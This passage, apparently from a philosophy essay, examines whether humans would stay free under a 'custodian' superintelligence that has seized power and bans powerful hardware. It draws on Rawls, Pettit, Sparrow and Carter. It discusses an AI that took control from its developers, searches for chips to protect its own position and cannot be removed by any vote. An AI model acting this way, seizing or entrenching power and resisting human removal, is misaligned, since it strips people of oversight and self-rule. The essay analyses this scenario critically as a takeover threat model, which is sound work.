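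Speech, assembly and travel would mostly survive levels 1 and 2. A speaker without a video site might reach fewer people, but Rawls distinguished a liberty from its worth, which depends on a person's means of using it. He would probably say that she still had freedom of speech but that it was worth less to her. He also left ownership of the means of production off his list of basic liberties. Chip factories and data centres look like means of production, which a just society may put under public ownership.

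Level 3 is harder to reconcile with the list. A laptop that holds someone's diary and letters is personal property, and a custodian that searched homes and luggage for graphics cards would also threaten the freedom of the person. People might accept such searches to prevent an AI that could enslave or kill them, but the custodian would be searching to keep its own power, which is not a reason that Rawls's rule allows.

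Political liberty would survive only in part. People could elect mayors and parliaments, set taxes and run schools, but no vote could remove the custodian or lift its limits on hardware. Some colonies had similar arrangements. In 1921 Britain gave Malta a parliament to run its local affairs but kept control of matters such as defence. The parliament made real decisions, but only while Britain allowed it to. Britain suspended the constitution in 1930, restored it, suspended it again in 1933 and revoked it in 1936.

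The most generous version of such rule is what Rawls calls a benevolent absolutism in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), a society that honours human rights but denies its members a meaningful role in political decisions. He doesn't count such a society as well ordered. Judged by Rawls's list, hardware denial is far better than confinement or constant surveillance, but the choice between levels 1 and 2 matters little, and political liberty is incomplete at every level.

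### Sparrow's argument that a friendly AI would be a master

Philip Pettit thinks a person can be unfree even if nobody ever interferes with her. His account, known as republican because of its roots in ancient Rome, defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. Well-made laws can restrict people without dominating them, because citizens can challenge the laws.

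Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, repeats the Roman view that a slave was unfree however much latitude the master allowed. Having a master was itself what made a person unfree, he told the online magazine Persuasion. He is answering Niko Kolodny, who has questioned whether freedom should be the central idea in republican politics and thinks the deeper complaint is about being another person's inferior. People under an AI custodian would hardly be better off on Kolodny's view, unless inferiority to a machine is easier to bear than inferiority to a person.

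In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), Robert Sparrow applies Pettit's account to AI. He starts from a 1970 remark by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky that once computers had control, people would live at the computers' sufferance and might, with luck, become their pets. Many researchers have since asked how to make a superintelligence friendly. Sparrow argues that even if they succeeded, people would still be pets. A kind owner may give a dog the run of the house, but only for as long as the owner chooses.

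Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only when this served people's interests would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. The AI might instead ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions. He replies that a government that listens is compatible with freedom only if citizens can stop it when it fails to convince them, which in the end requires the power to overthrow it. Most writers on superintelligence assume that people would not have this power.

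Sparrow's hardest case is an AI guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas to their limits. But he thinks people would still live under the AI's domination if it could harm them if it wanted to, and that they would be free only if it were unable to act against them.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Under a superintelligence, people would have reason to flatter their ruler and would find it harder to make plans. For example, people petitioning for better hospital scanners might begin with several paragraphs of thanks. They would have even more reason for caution under the custodian AI than under Sparrow's friendly machine, because the custodian has conflicting goals and has already taken power from them.

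Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would probably dominate people but doubts that this would be so bad. He points out that by the same argument people should hope there is no God, since God could also interfere at will. He then imagines a corrupted humanity planning to destroy every alien civilisation that might rival it, and argues that an AI that could intervene would be better than one that couldn't. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have under a ruler that interferes only when it is right to do so.

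Luck is not confident that a superintelligence would be such a ruler, and the custodian clearly isn't one, because it would take away people's machines to protect its own position. That might also save people from a rival AI that would have killed them, but only as a side effect, so the custodian would have no reason to stop once their safety no longer required it.

### The kindly slave-owner

Republicans often test accounts of freedom with the example of a slave whose owner never interferes. They say that if freedom were only the absence of interference, this slave would be free, which is absurd. Carter and Kramer agree that the slave has lost freedom but explain the loss differently.

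Part of their explanation is that the slave's options don't combine. She may be able to insult her owner or spend the evening with friends, but she probably can't do one and then the other. The other part is the probability of interference, since even a kind owner may change his mood, sell her, or die and leave her to a cruel heir. In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) count each possible interference in proportion to how likely it would be if she tried to act. The philosopher Goldwater observes that Carter and Kramer concede that her unfreedom then depends on the facts about her owner. Pettit, by contrast, thinks that a slave is necessarily unfree.

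On Carter and Shnayderman's account, a slave could be virtually as free as anyone else only if her owner were extremely unlikely to interfere with her whatever she did, to give or sell her to someone else, or to die before her without arranging for her release. He would also need some private reason for not freeing her now. They call this scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic".

A custodian could meet some of these conditions better than any human owner. It wouldn't have to die, and it might have nobody to sell people to, although it could replace itself with a successor that had different goals. But it would fail the condition about interference. If somebody published a way to build a rival AI on a laptop, the custodian would almost certainly collect the laptops or search for them. Even on Carter and Kramer's view, then, people's present liberties are worth less the more likely such a discovery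 is.

Small yearly risks also add up over a lifetime. If the chance that the custodian withdraws the freedom to travel is one in a thousand each year, a person who lives for 80 years has about an 8% chance of losing it. If the yearly chance is one in a hundred, the lifetime chance is about 55%. People have centuries of experience with human owners and governments, but they would have no record of earlier custodians from which to estimate the risk.

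In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) asks whether domination and the loss of negative liberty are the same thing or merely tend to occur together. Among humans they have nearly always occurred together, because powerful people rarely leave others alone for long. An AI whose goals never changed might dominate people without reducing their negative liberty.

Kramer describes a person strong enough to exploit everyone nearby but too shy and withdrawn ever to do so. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, calls this example the Gentle Giant. The neighbours don't change their behaviour to please the giant, and Kramer finds it absurd to call them severely unfree. A custodian would resemble the giant if it went off into space and let people build whatever they liked, but not if it kept guards at every chip factory.

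Critics also use the same example against Pettit to argue that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, then everyone is unfree. Carter and Shnayderman describe Mark, whose wife could stab him with a kitchen knife whenever he falls asleep. She has no wish to, but his life depends on her choice just as the slave's depends on her owner's. They are arguing against two philosophers who think any possible interference makes people unfree, whether or not it is arbitrary. Pettit can answer that Mark's wife could not kill him with impunity, because the police would arrest her.

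Other republicans have narrowed the claim further, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Strangers who could gang up on someone dominate him only if they know one another's intentions and have an obvious plan for acting together. A possible change of heart may also be ignorable, meaning that nobody would behave differently on learning that it won't happen. News that one husband is kind would matter a great deal to his wife's employer in a country where husbands may legally control their wives, but it would change nothing in a country where nobody expects husbands to do so. Critics reply that "ignorable" just means "very unlikely".

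These qualifications do not show that people under a custodian AI would escape domination, whether or not they show that ordinary citizens escape universal domination. The AI could act with complete impunity and would need no accomplices, and almost everyone would change their plans if they learned from a reliable source that it would never interfere again.

Pettit's account also has a weakness, because it implies that a custodian that can already interfere in every choice dominates people about as much when it leaves them free to travel as when it locks them in a shelter. Carter and Shnayderman make the same objection about slaves with gentle and brutal owners, and add that Pettit has acknowledged the problem. An account that stopped there would miss most of what mattered to the people in the shelter. Boccacci's compromise is that domination leaves people with options but makes their freedom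 less valuable. For example, a woman might be able to spend 20 years building up a newspaper but reasonably decide not to start, because the custodian could interfere at any time.

The case for a narrow form of hardware denial is therefore very strong if freedom means having options. It is weaker on Rawls's account, because political liberty is incomplete whichever policy the custodian chooses. Choosing the narrow form makes hardly any difference to freedom on Pettit's account unless something binds the custodian to keep its restrictions narrow.

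### What could bind a custodian

The custodian might have goals that made it incapable of wanting to take back people's liberties. Sparrow doubts both that people could build such a limit into a superintelligence and that a machine with one would still be a genuine agent. Luck answers the second doubt well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. But the first doubt is decisive here, because the custodian's developers have already failed to control what it wants.

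The custodian could still make its own goals permanent, perhaps to reassure people so that they worked harder, as a patient ruler in Thompson's model might. But people couldn't inspect a superintelligence's mind to check that the change was real. Permanent goals can also go wrong, since a custodian committed to protecting travel might have a strange idea of what counted as travel.

Other AIs could perhaps make a ruling AI keep its promises. Bales suggests in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a group of AI systems might create institutions that limit what each of them can do to people, especially if some of them cared about human welfare. Human liberties have often depended on rival powers that kept one another in check. But a single ruling AI would have no equals, and if there were several, people would depend on an agreement they had no power to enforce, like a slave whose owner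 behaves well because the neighbours would disapprove.

People might also have some leverage if the custodian valued what they made, because they could go on strike. This leverage would make interference less likely, so Carter and Kramer would count it as a gain in freedom. Pettit would want more than an incentive, because the custodian could stop valuing what people made once it learned to make better goods itself.

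That leaves the power to resist, which Sparrow regards as the final check on any government. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any single citizen, and that republican freedom is therefore self-contradictory. Human societies live with that danger, but people under a custodian would probably need an AI of comparable power to resist at all, and hardware denial exists to prevent them from building one.

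Slave-owners' laws show how much a single remaining ban can matter. In 1680 Virginia's legislators, fearing revolt, forbade enslaved people to carry weapons or to leave a plantation without a certificate, and objected to their gathering for feasts and burials. Suppose a kindly owner let enslaved people travel and meet as they pleased and kept only the ban on weapons. Their lives would be far better, and Carter and Kramer could measure the improvement. But they would still be slaves, and the remaining ban would help to keep them enslaved. Hardware denial is a similarly narrow ban.

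### Self-rule and a permanent ban

The accounts so far concern individuals, but a group can also lose control of its affairs. Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower humanity. Domination means that AIs hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives, for example because they lack food, shelter or company. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. Hardware denial at levels 1 and 2 would largely avoid incapacitation, but people would remain disenfranchised even if they all had comfortable houses and good jobs.

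Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that people are free when they take part in governing themselves as a community. Berlin distrusted this kind of positive liberty because a dictator can claim to speak for the community's true will, and a permanent minority can vote in every election and still be oppressed. His warning is sound, but people can regret losing the power to make every important decision without believing that their community has a single true will, just as a family that disagrees about where to live would still object if a stranger chose the house.

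Unlike earlier rulers, a custodian might never be replaced by the people it rules. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue rose in 1791 and founded Haiti in 1804, partly with weapons they had captured. India became independent in 1947 after decades of protest and negotiation. Human rulers grow tired, run out of money, quarrel and die, and their subjects can learn whatever they know. A custodian may have none of these weaknesses. If its power comes from being far more intelligent than people, and people may never make a mind greater than their own, they have no obvious way to regain control.

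Even if the custodian lifted the ban once its lead was safe, people would get back their graphics cards, scanners and scientific instruments, but not any say over the custodian.

A fair reply is that a permanent ban on one dangerous act is an ordinary limit of the kind free societies already have. John Stuart Mill thought nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery. Germany's 1949 constitution protects human dignity and democracy from any amendment. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no end date, and hardly anyone feels less free because they can never own nerve gas. Scher and colleagues want governments to forbid superintelligence, at least for now. Sparrow thinks the danger of having a master is a strong reason to stop research that might produce one. If people would be wise to adopt such a ban themselves, it seems odd to call it the end of their freedom when a custodian adopts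 it for them.

The ban might not greatly reduce people's chance of self-rule. By Sparrow's argument, a superintelligence that overthrew the custodian would become their new master, however friendly it was. To govern themselves again, people would need a superintelligence that removed the custodian and then gave up its own power, or a tool they could reliably control. They had already tried to build a controllable AI with better equipment, but they produced the custodian instead.

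These are good reasons to think that the rule is reasonable, but they don't show that people would be free under it, because people who impose a ban on themselves can also end it. A country can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice, and Germans could adopt a new constitution. Most of them never want to, which is partly why the rules feel so light. Under a custodian, even if people proved to their own satisfaction that they could build a safe AI and voted unanimously to lift the ban, the custodian could leave it in place.
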